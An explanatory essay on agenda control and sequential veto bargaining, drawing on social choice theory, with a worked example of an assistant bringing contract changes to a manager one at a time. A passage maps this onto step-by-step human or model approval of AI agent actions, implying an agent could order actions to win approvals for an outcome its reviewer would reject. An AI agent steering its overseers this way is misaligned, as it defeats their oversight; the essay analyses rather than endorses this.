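# Leading a veto-holder through individually acceptable steps to an outcome it would reject outright

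## What does it mean to lead a veto-holder step by step?

Someone who can only accept or refuse proposals may accept every proposal in a series and still end with an outcome they would have refused at the start. Suppose a manager at a small firm has a draft contract with a cleaning company that charges $2,000 a month, lets either side leave with one month's notice, and makes the cleaners pay for whatever they break. An assistant negotiates with the company and brings changes to the manager one at a time. The company will lower the price to $1,900 if the firm accepts a year's notice. It will add a weekly visit if the firm pays each quarter in advance. It will also clean the windows if its liability for damage is capped at one month's fee, and it will freeze the price if the contract renews automatically every three years. The manager accepts all four changes, and the firm is now committed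 for years, pays in advance, and can recover little if something goes wrong. If the assistant had shown the manager the final contract alongside the draft on the first day, the manager would have kept the draft.

Economists and political scientists study how this can happen, and to whom, in work on agenda control, and philosophers study it in work on choices spread out over time. The question also matters to people who supervise AI models by approving their actions one after another.

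### The terms

The assistant in the example is the *proposer*, which decides which options come forward and in what order. Political economists usually say "agenda setter", the term that *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) used for a group with a monopoly over what voters get to vote on. The manager is the *veto-holder*, who can accept or refuse a proposal but cannot put forward alternatives, and nothing changes without her consent. The arrangement is common. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) mentions search committees that put candidates to their organisations, company boards that need shareholders to approve an initiative, and school boards whose budgets citizens must ratify. Most real managers have more power than this, since they can strike out a clause or ask for the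 old draft back. The definition excludes those powers because the question is how much protection the right to refuse gives on its own.

The *starting state* is how things stood before the first proposal, which here is the original draft. The *status quo* is what stays in place if the veto-holder refuses the present proposal, and it changes each time she accepts one. If the manager refuses the assistant's fourth change, she keeps the contract as amended three times, not the original draft. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a legislature that works this way. In each round the agenda setter proposes a policy, the legislators vote on it against the current default, and the winner becomes the default for the next round. Only the policy that survives the last vote takes effect, much as only the contract the parties finally sign binds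 the firm.

Each of the manager's decisions is a *pairwise choice*, a choice between exactly two options, here the proposal and the status quo. The four changes produce five versions of the contract, counting the draft, and so ten possible pairs. The manager faces only four of them, and she never has to choose between the draft and the final contract. The share of pairs she faces shrinks as the series grows. With a hundred proposals, she would face 100 of 5,050 possible pairs.

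A preference is a comparison in someone's mind, while an approval is an act. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson suggested defining preferences by choices alone, but economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006). The distinction matters here because a manager may approve a clause that she does not prefer. She may not have noticed how it hurts her, or she may think it too small to argue over. Preferences are *transitive* if whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the manager's preferences over the five contracts are transitive and she has a view on every pair, she can rank the contracts from best to worst, allowing for ties. If her preferences run in a circle, no such ranking exists.

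A *myopic* veto-holder judges a proposal as if it were the last one, while a *farsighted* veto-holder judges it by the final outcome she expects it to lead to. When asked about the year's notice, a myopic manager weighs $100 a month against the freedom to leave quickly. A farsighted manager also considers what the cleaners will want once the firm can no longer leave quickly. Penn (2009) models this kind of foresight in *A Model of Farsighted Voting*, where voters value a policy both for what it brings them today and for the policies likely to replace it. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner point out that a veto-holder who expects further offers has a reason to turn down a proposal she prefers to the status quo, in the hope of getting a better one. In their model the bargaining stops at the first acceptance, so, unlike the manager, she never has to worry about what accepting will lead to.

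### What needs explaining

Call the starting state $x_0$ and the states after each accepted proposal $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$. Two things are true together:

- at every step $k$ from 1 to $n$, the veto-holder accepts $x_k$ when the alternative is $x_{k-1}$;
- at the outset, with a full description of both states in front of her, she would have refused $x_n$ when the alternative was $x_0$.

An outcome that fails the second comparison is one she would have *rejected outright*. The words "at the outset" are there because her preferences may change along the way. If a manager likes the final contract by the time she signs it but would have turned it down on the first day, that still counts as a case.

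The standard is demanding because the manager must end up with a contract she considers worse than the draft. If the four changes leave her with a contract slightly better than the draft, while the cleaning company takes nearly all the gain from the deal, she has bargained poorly but does not meet the standard. An outsider's opinion that the final contract is unwise is irrelevant, since the comparison uses only her preferences.

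The best-known theorems on steering decisions through a sequence of pairwise choices, beginning with Richard McKelvey's from 1976, concern committees that vote by majority. Whether one person with a veto can be steered in a similar way is a separate question.

### Bad offers, deception and drift

Suppose instead that the firm's present cleaning contract runs out tonight, and the company offers a single renewal at $3,000 a month. The manager resents the price but signs, because an office with no cleaners would be worse. Romer and Rosenthal analysed this kind of take-it-or-leave-it proposal, where rejecting the offer means accepting a fallback. One of their examples comes from Oregon, where voters had to approve a school district's budget each year if it went above a legal limit. The limit started from a base related to the district's spending in 1916 and grew by 6% a year, so it could be far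 below what voters wanted to spend. In their model, a lower fallback lets the school board win approval for a larger budget. Those who vote for such a budget may resent it, but they prefer it to the fallback in a direct comparison, so this is not a case of the kind defined above. The model also leaves out what makes a series interesting, which is that accepted proposals change the fallback for later ones. Oregon's school board did not control its fallback, whereas the assistant helps to create the fallback for the fourth proposal by getting the manager to accept the first three.

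Deception is different from steering. If the assistant tells the manager that the year's notice binds only the cleaners, she approves terms the contract doesn't contain, and the remedy is to tell her the truth. Steering, in the sense used here, needs no false belief about what a step does. The slides for *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), which models legislatures, state that everyone's preferences are common knowledge, including the agenda setter's. The agenda setter in that model gets her results by choosing what to propose and when. The line is harder to draw when every statement is true but the picture is partial, as when an assistant describes each clause accurately but never shows the manager the whole contract. That case belongs with steering, because there are no false statements to correct.

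Drift resembles steering but has no proposer who is aiming for an outcome. The economist Alfred Kahn described it in 1966 as "the tyranny of small decisions". In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), he imagines a hundred consumers whose individual choices together push the market into one large decision, which they might have voted against if anyone had put it to them. Nobody arranged the order of their purchases. A single person can also drift, without a second party. *Dynamic Choice* (2007), another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deals with series of choices that serve a person's own concerns badly even though each choice seemed well suited to them.

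In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh uses the term broadly, for any situation in which a decision that someone finds appealing materially raises the chance that *others* will later take a decision that this person opposes. The contract example differs in that the same manager approves every step. Slippery slopes in Volokh's sense can be unplanned, but some are deliberate. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)* quotes a mayor of Stockton, California, who supported her city's ban on assault rifles and told a television interviewer that gun control had to go one step at a time, starting with that ban.

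The manager may find it hard to tell steering from drift. Whether the assistant planned the whole sequence or merely passed on each request from the cleaning company as it came in, the four approvals and the final contract are the same. But what she should expect next is different, because drift reaches a weak spot in her judgement only by accident, while a proposer who knows about the weak spot can choose proposals and arrange their order to use it.

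### Approving an AI agent's steps

An *AI agent* is an AI model that carries out a task through many actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Under step-by-step approval, the agent shows a *reviewer* what it is about to do and waits for the reviewer to allow or refuse it. The reviewer may be a person or another AI model. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, gives an example in its documentation in which the agent asks to run a project's tests. The screen shows the command with a short description, and the user can allow it once, allow commands of that form from then on, or say no. Anthropic explains that in most interactive sessions a second model now reviews actions in place of the user by default. In the terms above, the agent is the proposer, the reviewer is the veto-holder, and the status quo is the condition of the files, accounts and messages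 after the last action that went through. The agent's *trajectory* is the full ordered record of its actions and their results in one task. This closely resembles the contract example, with two differences. A reviewer can often attach a comment to a refusal, which is a little more than a bare veto. An approved action also usually takes effect at once, whereas the manager's four approvals bind nobody until somebody signs.

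### Five conditions

We can't tell from the contract story why the manager said yes each time, because several quite different explanations would fit. Volokh faces the same problem with slippery slopes. He starts from an idealised world where voters and legislators are fully rational, have unlimited time for politics, and each have a single favourite position, liking other options less the further they are from it. He argues that slippery slopes are unlikely in such a world, then looks at how real people depart from it. This helps because one slope can have several causes. A gun register might lead to confiscation because voters ignored the register as too small a change to bother with, or because the register makes confiscation easier to carry out. Someone who wanted the register without the confiscation would need a different safeguard in each case.

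Five conditions describe the corresponding ideal for a single veto-holder. Two concern what she wants, and three concern whether her answers express it.

1. Her preferences are consistent, in the sense of being transitive. A manager whose preferences run in a circle might like the second contract better than the draft and the third better than the second, and still like the draft better than the third.

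2. Her preferences are stable. She ranks the contracts in June as she ranked them in March. A manager who has meanwhile grown used to long notice periods may accept in June what she would have thrown out in March.

3. She lets no loss through. The largest loss in one step that a veto-holder lets pass, because she does not notice it or because it seems negligible, is her *tolerance*, and this condition sets it at zero. A manager who waves through any increase under $10 a month does not meet it.

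4. She sees the whole resulting state. She compares the entire contract as it would stand with the entire contract as it stands now, including the way a new clause works together with older ones. Payment in advance may look harmless, and so may a cap on damages. Together they leave the firm with no unpaid bill to hold back when the cleaners break something that costs more than the cap.

5. Refusing leaves things as they are. When she says no, she keeps the contract as it stood before the proposal, and her earlier approvals have not made saying no more expensive. The condition fails if the assistant, on the strength of the first three approvals, has sent the only rival cleaning company away, and the present one will walk out unless it gets the fourth change.

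## What can a proposer do to a committee that votes by majority?

A committee that votes by majority can end with an outcome that every member would have rejected outright, even if each member meets all five conditions. This can happen because a majority can pass a change over the objection of the member it hurts, and a proposer who chooses the order of proposals can arrange for each change to hurt a different member.

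### Three voters and four plans

Ali and colleagues open their study of legislatures with an example small enough to check by hand. A committee of three has to settle on one of four plans, w, x, y or z. The proposer, who has no vote, likes w best, then x, then y, then z. The voters rank the plans like this, best first:

- voter 1: z, w, x, y
- voter 2: x, y, z, w
- voter 3: y, z, w, x

The starting state is z, the proposer's least favourite. Suppose for now that the voters are myopic. The proposer puts forward y, then x, then w.

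| Vote | Status quo | Proposal | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | y | voters 2 and 3 | voter 1 |
| 2 | y | x | voters 1 and 2 | voter 3 |
| 3 | x | w | voters 1 and 3 | voter 2 |

All three proposals pass, and the proposer gets her favourite plan, w. Yet all three voters prefer z to w, so w would have lost by three votes to none if anyone had put it against z on the first day.

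Voter 2 begins with her third choice. She supports the first two changes, which bring her second choice and then her first, but she loses the last vote and ends with her last choice. Voter 1 loses the first vote, falling from her first choice to her last, and then climbs two places. Voter 3 loses the second vote. Each of them falls three places in the vote she loses and gains only one place in each of the two she wins. If any one of them had held a veto, the series would have stopped at the change she opposed.

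The majority prefers y to z, x to y and w to x, but it also prefers z to w. Political scientists call this a *majority cycle*. It can arise even though no voter here has circular preferences, because a different pair of voters makes up the majority from one vote to the next, and different pairs can have different preferences. The proposer could do much less without cycles. If the majority's preferences over the plans were transitive, one plan would beat all the others, and no series of proposals could lead myopic voters away from it.

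### McKelvey's theorem

Four plans and three hand-picked rankings may look like a contrivance. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that cycles are close to unavoidable once a policy has two or more dimensions, that is, two or more quantities that can vary separately. Take a town council that sets a budget for roads and a budget for schools. Each possible policy is a point on a map, with roads along one axis and schools along the other. McKelvey's assumptions then come to this:

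- each councillor has an *ideal point* on the map, and of any two policies prefers the one nearer to it;
- the council votes by majority on each proposal against the status quo, and the councillors vote myopically;
- no policy is *unbeaten*, which means that for every policy there is another that a majority prefers.

Under these assumptions, a finite series of proposals leads from any policy on the map to any other, and each proposal wins a majority against the one before it.

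The third assumption nearly always holds. A line across the map is a *median line* if no more than half of the ideal points lie on either side of it. With an odd number of voters, a policy is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. This requires a rare symmetry in the ideal points, which a small change in one councillor's wishes can destroy. With a single dimension, however, there is an unbeaten policy, because the median voter's ideal point beats every other.

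The geometry in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) helps explain how the proposer can move the committee from one policy to another. Any point on the straight path between the status quo and its mirror image across a median line wins a majority against the status quo, because everyone on or beyond the median line is nearer to the new point. Unless the median lines all cross at one place, some median line has both the status quo and the centre of the voters on the same side. The mirror image across that line is farther from the centre than the status quo is, so the proposer can always get a majority to take a step outwards. She can repeat this until the status quo is so remote that a majority will accept almost anything closer in, and then propose the outcome she wanted.

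Later work relaxed the assumption about distance. McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) required only that preferences be continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. The policies a proposer can reach include *Pareto-dominated* ones, which every voter likes less than some other available policy, as all three voters liked w less than z. Norman Schofield's *Instability of Simple Dynamic Games* (1978) assumed smooth preferences and found that, given enough dimensions, majority cycles exist even among policies that lie very close together. A proposer can then move a committee a long way in small steps.

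### How many votes it takes

The theorem guarantees a finite series, but it can be very long. Two assumptions also help the proposer a great deal: she knows every voter's preferences, and voters will vote for a proposal they like only barely better than the status quo. Feld and colleagues make both assumptions and still find strong limits on what she can do.

The *yolk* is the smallest circle that touches every median line. Its centre marks the middle of the voters' wishes, and its radius $r$ measures how far the committee is from having an unbeaten policy. If the status quo is at distance $d$ from the centre, one accepted proposal can move the committee no farther than $d + 2r$ from the centre, and $k$ accepted proposals no farther than $d + 2kr$. Whatever the size of the yolk, the proposer can reach any point closer to the centre than the status quo in at most two votes. So a proposer needs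 little agenda planning to reach a moderate outcome, but needs many votes to reach an extreme one if the yolk is small.

To make the most of each vote, the proposals also have to swing back and forth across the map, more and more widely. A committee might well reject such large changes, or have a rule against them. Suppose no proposal may differ from the status quo by more than a distance $s$. A single vote can then take the committee from distance $d$ to at most $\sqrt{d^2 + 2rs}$. In Feld and colleagues' numerical example, $r$ is 1 and $s$ is 6. A proposer at distance 2 can still get to 4 in one vote, but from 10 she can get only to 10.6, and from 30 only to 30.2. By these formulas, getting from 2 to 30 takes at least 14 votes without the limit and at least 75 with it.

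In two dimensions, limiting the size of steps may stop outward movement altogether at some distance. Feld and colleagues offer this only as an impression from Schofield's later work, and they don't expect it to hold in three or more dimensions.

How reassuring this is depends on how large yolks are in practice. Feld and colleagues expect them to be small relative to the spread of the voters' ideal points, and to shrink as the number of voters grows, so a committee of three is more exposed to the proposer than a parliament is. But even for a committee of three, the bounds overstate how quickly the proposer can move policy. If the three ideal points form an equilateral triangle with the status quo in the middle, reaching a policy just under $4r$ away takes at least three votes, while the general formula allows for two.

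### A flying club and some laboratory committees

*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), by Charles Plott and Michael Levine, grew partly out of a practical problem. Plott and Levine belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose how many aircraft of each type to have in its fleet. Preliminary meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members had strong, conflicting opinions about which was best. The club would meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded from their research that, within some range of circumstances, a person who controls only the agenda can control the decision, but they did not know how wide that range was.

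A follow-up, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), describes the experimental evidence as leaving little doubt that the order in which a committee eliminates options can strongly influence its final choice. But the clear cases came from experiments that severely restricted conversation among the members. If the three voters in the example could talk freely before the first vote, they might well notice that they all preferred z to w.

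Committees without a single proposer seem to wander much less than the theorem would allow. *Stopping rules for majority voting* (Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1978 experiment in which groups of five chose a point on a blackboard by a series of majority votes, and any member could make a proposal. When an unbeaten point existed, the groups ended at it or near it. When the experimenters shifted the ideal points so that no unbeaten point existed, the groups still ended surprisingly close to the same place. This is little evidence of what would happen if one proposer controlled every proposal and had a destination in mind, because that proposer could deliberately follow a cycle towards it.

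### When farsighted voters know the agenda

If the voters are farsighted instead, and the proposer has to announce the whole agenda before voting starts, their foresight gives them considerable protection. Shepsle and Weingast's *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981) studies committees in which everyone acts strategically, and concludes that the rules for constructing an agenda limit what a majority can end up choosing.

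Their result depends on a relation called *covering*. Policy A covers policy B if a majority prefers A to B and every policy that beats A also beats B. The proposer cannot use an agenda fixed in advance to reach any policy that the starting state covers. In the example, z covers w, because all three voters prefer z to w, and y, the only plan that beats z, also beats w. So starting from z, the proposer cannot reach w this way, however many votes she schedules.

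The best outcome the proposer can get is x. She announces that the committee will first vote on x against z, and then on the winner against y. Farsighted voters work backwards and see that x would beat y in the second vote, while z would lose to it. The first vote is therefore a choice between x and y as final outcomes, and voters 1 and 2 choose x. Voter 1 votes against z, her favourite, because it would lose the second vote.

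When policies are points on a map, farsightedness can protect voters strongly. Feld and colleagues put the outer limit for farsighted voters and a fixed agenda at $d + 4r$, however long the agenda is, whereas with myopic voters each extra vote adds another $2r$. They also point out that Shepsle and Weingast, who thought the constraint was loose, used examples with only three voters, and that the yolk is usually smaller with more voters. *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control* (Banks, 1985) showed that the set of outcomes open to the proposer can be even smaller.

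These results cover only agendas in which each new proposal faces the winner of the previous vote. Actual committees, including the US Congress, often use other types. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* extends the analysis to every type of agenda that common parliamentary practice allows, and finds that the proposer's influence grows again, even over voters who act strategically.

### When the proposer decides as she goes along

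A proposer who brings proposals one at a time does not have to publish the list beforehand. Ali and colleagues study a proposer who chooses each proposal after seeing how the last vote went. This gives her flexibility, but she cannot commit to later proposals, so she cannot credibly threaten the voters with one she would not want to make when the time came. The voters are farsighted and know that a fixed number of votes remains.

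In the example, the proposer gains more from flexibility than from commitment. Reasoning backwards from the last vote shows that with three votes left, she gets w, the plan that no fixed agenda would have given her.

With one vote left, the proposer offers her favorite of the plans that a majority prefers to the status quo. She offers y if the status quo is z, x if it is y, and w if it is x, and each of these offers passes.

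With two votes left and z as the status quo, the proposer offers y. The voters know that if they accept, y will lose to x in the last vote, and if they refuse, z will lose to y. They are therefore choosing between x and y as the final outcome, and voters 1 and 2 accept to get x. If the status quo is y instead, she offers x. Accepting leads to w and refusing leads to x, so voters 1 and 3 accept to get w.

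With three votes left and z as the status quo, she again offers y. Accepting leads to w by the second of those two paths, and refusing leads to x by the first. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so the proposal passes.

The proposer makes the same proposals that worked on the myopic voters, y then x then w, but the votes differ. Each of the three votes is in effect a choice between w and x, so voters 1 and 3 always vote in favour and voter 2 always votes against. Voter 1 begins by voting for y, the plan she likes least, because she can see that it leads to her second choice.

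All three voters still prefer z to w, but they cannot hold on to it. If z were still in place at the last vote, the proposer would offer y, and voters 2 and 3 would accept. If voter 3 could commit now to refusing y, z would survive and all three voters would be better off than they are with w. But when the last vote came, she would prefer y to z and have no reason to keep her word. Ali and colleagues leave open how far voters could protect themselves by forming blocs.

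The general result depends on a condition called *manipulability*. A problem is manipulable if, for every policy other than the proposer's favourite, there is another policy that both she and a majority strictly prefer. When a problem is manipulable, the number of policies is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two, the proposer gets her favourite from every starting state, provided the number of votes is at least the number of policies minus one. If the problem is not manipulable, there are starting states from which she cannot get it.

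A small change to the example shows how the condition can fail. Suppose a majority preferred x to both w and z, and preferred w to y. The only option the proposer likes better than x is w, but the majority would not move from x to w, so a committee that started at z would end at x however many votes it held. The proposer would do better if she could commit to proposing w first and y second, because the voters would then accept w to avoid y. Without the commitment, they know that she would offer x in the second vote, because she prefers it to y, so they refuse w.

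Manipulability is hard to satisfy when there are only a few plans, but it almost always holds on a map with three or more dimensions. Ali and colleagues prove this for voters and proposers who judge policies by distance, as long as no four ideal points lie in one plane (with more than three dimensions, this must be true for every choice of three). The proof uses small steps that benefit a majority much more than they hurt the proposer. Suppose the proposer's ideal point is at distance $D$ from the status quo, and she values a policy at minus half its squared distance from that point. A sideways step of length $\varepsilon$, at right angles to the direction of her ideal point, lowers her payoff by only $\varepsilon^2/2$. In three dimensions the sideways directions fill a whole plane, and a majority gains from at least one of them, by an amount roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$. The proposer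 then tilts the step slightly towards her own ideal point. A tilt of length $\delta$ gains her about $\delta D$, so a tilt of the order of $\varepsilon^2$ makes up for her loss, and for small enough steps it reduces the majority's gain only slightly.

The result holds even if the voters nearly agree with one another and the proposer wants something far from what any of them wants. With enough rounds of voting, she gets what she wants, or something as close to it as she likes. The voters are safer with fewer dimensions. On a single dimension, if the status quo lies between the proposer's ideal point and the median voter's, no other policy is better for both her and a majority. In two dimensions, manipulability fails whenever her ideal point lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideal points. A proposer facing a two-dimensional question therefore has a reason to add a third dimension,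 even one on which the status quo already suits her perfectly.

These theorems depend on demanding conditions. The proposer must know everyone's preferences, the voters must reason flawlessly to the end of the series, and many votes may be needed. Ali and colleagues cite findings that the chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence on policy, which fits the direction of the result but falls far short of dictatorship. The theorems do establish that foresight alone does not safeguard a committee. In the example, foresight changes why the voters say yes but not the outcome.

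### Deadlines

The backward reasoning starts from a last vote. Ali and colleagues compare their model with one in which the proposer can always make another proposal, and the process ends only when she stops or the voters reject one. In that model, a proposer who starts from z can get no further than y. If the committee ever reached x, she would propose w next and win. At y, accepting either x or w would therefore lead to w, and a majority prefers y to w, so the voters reject both. At z they accept y because they know it will last. With a final vote, she could offer x and the voters would believe that nothing would follow it, but they have no such assurance when she can always propose again.

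*Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (Diermeier and Fong, 2008) gives an example in which three players divide six dollars, in whole dollars, by majority vote. Player 1 is the proposer and also votes. A player opposes a proposal only if it would leave her strictly worse off. The initial division is 1, 2 and 3 dollars for players 1, 2 and 3. If there is only one vote, player 1 proposes 4, 2 and 0. Player 2 doesn't oppose this because she keeps her 2 dollars, and player 3's vote doesn't matter because the other two are a majority.

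If the proposer is likely to get another chance, player 2 refuses that offer. She can see that player 3, once left with nothing, will have no reason to oppose a split of 6, 0, 0. Although neither cares about the other, player 2 can protect her own two dollars only by making sure that player 3 keeps two dollars as well, so the outcome is an even split of 2, 2, 2. In a second example, five players start with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 dollars. The proposer would get seven of the ten dollars in a single vote, but can end up with only four if the question may be reopened, with three of the others receiving two dollars each.

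A known deadline removes this protection. In the three-player example, if everyone knows there will be exactly two votes, the proposer offers 4, 2, 0 in the first. Player 3 will end with nothing whether it passes or fails, because if it failed, the proposer would make the same offer in the last vote and player 2 would accept it. Player 3 therefore doesn't oppose it, the proposal passes, and in the last vote the proposer takes all six dollars. She would get four dollars if there were only one vote, and two if there were no fixed end.

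Ali and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern for problems with finitely many policies and no indifference. If the number of votes is fixed, having more of them never hurts the proposer, but a process with no limit on votes is never better for her than a single vote. She may therefore gain by inventing a deadline, for instance by declaring a crisis or by tying her proposal to a matter that has a real deadline, such as a debt ceiling. The voters need not know the deadline from the start. In problems about dividing money under majority rule, they only need to learn of it three votes before the end.

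Diermeier and Fong are more cautious about how much protection reopening gives. Their model also has equilibria in which the proposer picks her allies at random and ends up with almost everything. These disappear if the legislature must first decide whether to take up the matter. They built the model partly because laboratory experiments and a study of how Congress distributes transport projects among districts suggested that real proposers do well, but less well than the standard theory of one-off offers implies.

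Dougherty and colleagues tested different ways of ending the votes. They put student volunteers into groups of five, and a randomly chosen member made a proposal before each vote. Some groups stopped after fifteen minutes, others when a majority voted to adjourn, and others when a designated chair decided to. There were few differences between the groups with a time limit and those that voted to adjourn. When the chair decided, the outcomes were more favourable to the chair, and the voting could go on for more than three times as many rounds. Chairs apparently didn't benefit by wearing people down, because those who kept their groups voting longer did not get outcomes closer to their own ideal points. The experiment suggests that the power to end the voting is an advantage by itself, but it doesn't test a single proposer with a deadline, because the proposers changed at random.

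### Raising the majority

A committee might try to protect itself by requiring more than a simple majority. Ali and colleagues work out what this achieves when the proposer can attach payments or local spending to her proposals, so that she can always take something from one voter and spread part of it among the others. If a proposal needs the votes of $q$ out of $n$ voters, she can get her favourite outcome from any starting state in

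$$\left\lceil \frac{n}{n-q} \right\rceil$$

votes, where the brackets mean rounding up. Three votes are enough for any requirement up to two-thirds. With nine voters and a requirement of eight, the formula gives nine votes, since she can leave only one voter out of each winning coalition and has to go round the table taking from them in turn. A stricter rule slows her down without stopping her, as long as she can do without at least one voter each time. If a proposal needs all $n$ votes, the formula divides by zero and the theorem no longer applies, because every voter then has a veto.

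## Can a single veto-holder with consistent preferences be led astray?

A single veto-holder who meets all five conditions cannot end with an outcome she would have rejected outright. The number of proposals, their order and the proposer's skill make no difference.

### The proof

Write $a \succsim b$ for "she considers $a$ at least as good as $b$". Suppose she is myopic. If she accepts $x_k$ when the status quo is $x_{k-1}$, then she considers $x_k$ at least as good, so a series of accepted proposals gives

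$$x_n \succsim x_{n-1} \succsim \dots \succsim x_1 \succsim x_0.$$

Her preferences are transitive, so she weakly prefers the final outcome to the starting state, $x_n \succsim x_0$. Proposals she refuses leave the status quo unchanged and drop out of the chain. She would therefore have accepted the final outcome if someone had proposed it at the start. This also holds if she refuses whenever she is indifferent, because she must then have strictly preferred each proposal she accepted, and so she strictly prefers the end to the start.

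The proof needs all five conditions. When the manager accepts the fourth change to her cleaning contract, we can infer that she likes the new contract at least as much as the previous one only if she vetoes every loss, compares the two contracts as wholes, and could have kept the previous one by refusing. We can combine her four answers only if her ranking stayed the same throughout, and we need transitivity to conclude from them that she likes the final contract at least as much as the draft. Since she would rather have kept the draft, at least one condition must have failed. On the committee of three, transitivity fails, because a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even when each member's preferences are transitive.

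A farsighted manager may accept a contract she likes less than the present one because she expects it to lead to something better. If the assistant hints at a big price cut later, she might agree to a year's notice now. If the price cut never arrives, she is left with a contract she likes less than the draft. A myopic manager would have refused, because she compares each new contract only with the present one. So myopia protects a lone veto-holder whatever the proposer does later, even though it left the committee open to manipulation.

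A farsighted veto-holder who predicts correctly is safe for a different reason. She could keep the starting state by refusing every proposal, so she has no reason to choose a path that leads anywhere worse. Anesi and Duggan (2015), in *Dynamic Bargaining and External Stability with Veto Players*, study endless bargaining in which people live with each period's status quo and care about present and future outcomes. Their proofs imply that if one person makes all the proposals and everyone is patient enough, the process settles on an outcome that every veto-holder likes at least as much as the starting state.

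### Giving one committee member a veto

Suppose one of the three voters from the previous section gets a veto, so that a proposal needs her vote as well as a majority. The voters are myopic, the starting state is z, and the proposer again tries y, then x, then w.

| Who holds the veto | y against z | x against y | w against x | Where the series stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| voter 1 | refuses | | | z |
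| voter 2 | accepts | accepts | refuses | x |
| voter 3 | accepts | refuses | | y |

The proposer fails to get w no matter who holds the veto. In this example, the series stops at the veto-holder's first choice, so she would veto any later proposal. With other rankings, she might be stuck at an outcome that she prefers to z but that is not her first choice.

The veto does not protect the other committee members in the same way. If voter 2 holds it, the committee ends at x, which voters 1 and 3 both rank below z. If voter 3 holds it, the committee ends at y, voter 1's last choice.

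Foresight doesn't necessarily protect the colleagues either. In one of Anesi and Duggan's examples, a group of four chooses among four options. A change needs the votes of both veto-holders and at least one of the other two members, and everyone is equally likely to make the next proposal. The two members without vetoes both like the starting state best, yet the group settles permanently on an option that each of them ranks third. They vote for it because if either of them blocks it, the other may propose next and could join with the veto-holders to pass the option that the first one likes least.

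A veto rules out cycles if the veto-holder's preferences are transitive. Every winning group must include her, so a cycle would require her to prefer each option to the one before it. By transitivity, she would then have to prefer an option to itself, which is impossible.

Social choice theorists measure how well a voting rule resists cycles by its *Nakamura number*. *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games* (Kumabe and Mihara, 2008) defines this as the size of the smallest collection of winning groups with no member in common. For three voters under majority rule, the number is three, because no voter belongs to all three of the pairs 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 3. Nakamura's 1979 theorem, restated in *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011), shows that if there are fewer options than the Nakamura number, the group's preferences never cycle as long as no member's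 do. With that many options or more, some combination of individual preferences produces a cycle.

When a rule requires $q$ votes out of $n$, the Nakamura number is $n/(n-q)$, rounded up. Ali and colleagues point out that the same expression gives the number of votes a proposer needs when she can attach payments to her proposals. A rule requiring eight votes out of nine can't produce a cycle with eight or fewer options. If one person has a veto, every winning group contains her, so every collection of winning groups has a common member. The Nakamura number is then infinite by definition, and no number of options can produce a cycle.

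The order of proposals can still matter on a committee where one voter has a veto. When voter 2 has the veto, x would lose a direct vote against z because voters 1 and 3 prefer z. The proposer can reach x only by first replacing z with y, with support from voters 2 and 3, and then replacing y with x, with support from voters 1 and 2. This works because the proposer can change the second supporter between votes, even though voter 2 must agree both times.

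### Why a series adds nothing to a single offer

With only one veto-holder, the proposer cannot switch partners between proposals. If the veto-holder accepts every proposal in a series, she considers the final outcome at least as good as the starting state, so she would also have accepted it as a single take-it-or-leave-it offer at the start.

Splitting a change into steps can even leave the proposer worse off. Let $A(x)$ be the set of outcomes the veto-holder would accept when the status quo is $x$. If she accepts $x_1$, everything at least as good as $x_1$ is also at least as good as $x_0$, so

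$$A(x_1) \subseteq A(x_0).$$

Romer and Rosenthal prove, as a lemma about individual voters, that the better the status quo is for a voter, the fewer proposals she approves. Each acceptance by a single veto-holder therefore leaves the proposer with the same options or fewer. Under majority rule, an acceptance can create new options, which is how the proposer on the committee of three reached w.

The result also holds when the veto-holder is farsighted and both sides know how many votes remain. Ali and colleagues find that, under any voting rule, the final outcome is the one the proposer would reach by making her favourite acceptable improvement once for each vote. With a lone veto-holder, only the first improvement has any effect. If a further change suited both sides, the veto-holder would have accepted it from the start, and the proposer would have chosen it then. Inventing a deadline doesn't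 help the proposer here either. In *Rethinking Political Bargaining*, Primo (2002) models a single proposer who can make an indefinite number of proposals, as in much of American government, and finds that the outcome is the same as in Romer and Rosenthal's one-vote model, however many periods there are.

So a proposer who could ask for the whole change at once, and who knows that the veto-holder meets the conditions, has no strategic reason to break it into pieces. There may be innocent reasons, since some results take several steps to produce and people often work out what they want as they go. But if the assistant has already finished the contract and brings it to the manager one clause at a time, the manager has some reason to suspect that he doubts she would accept the whole.

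### A school budget in numbers

Romer and Rosenthal's model, usually called the setter model, makes it easy to calculate how much is lost by going step by step. In the model, a school board wants as large a budget as possible and knows what the voters want. Suppose that, instead of a whole electorate, there is just one voter, who can veto any budget. Her ideal budget is $4 million, she judges other budgets by their distance from it, and the district spends nothing if she refuses.

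The board can get $8 million with one offer. That is as far above her ideal as zero is below it, so she is indifferent between the two, and in the model she accepts when indifferent. If she instead rejected such offers, the board could still get slightly less than $8 million.

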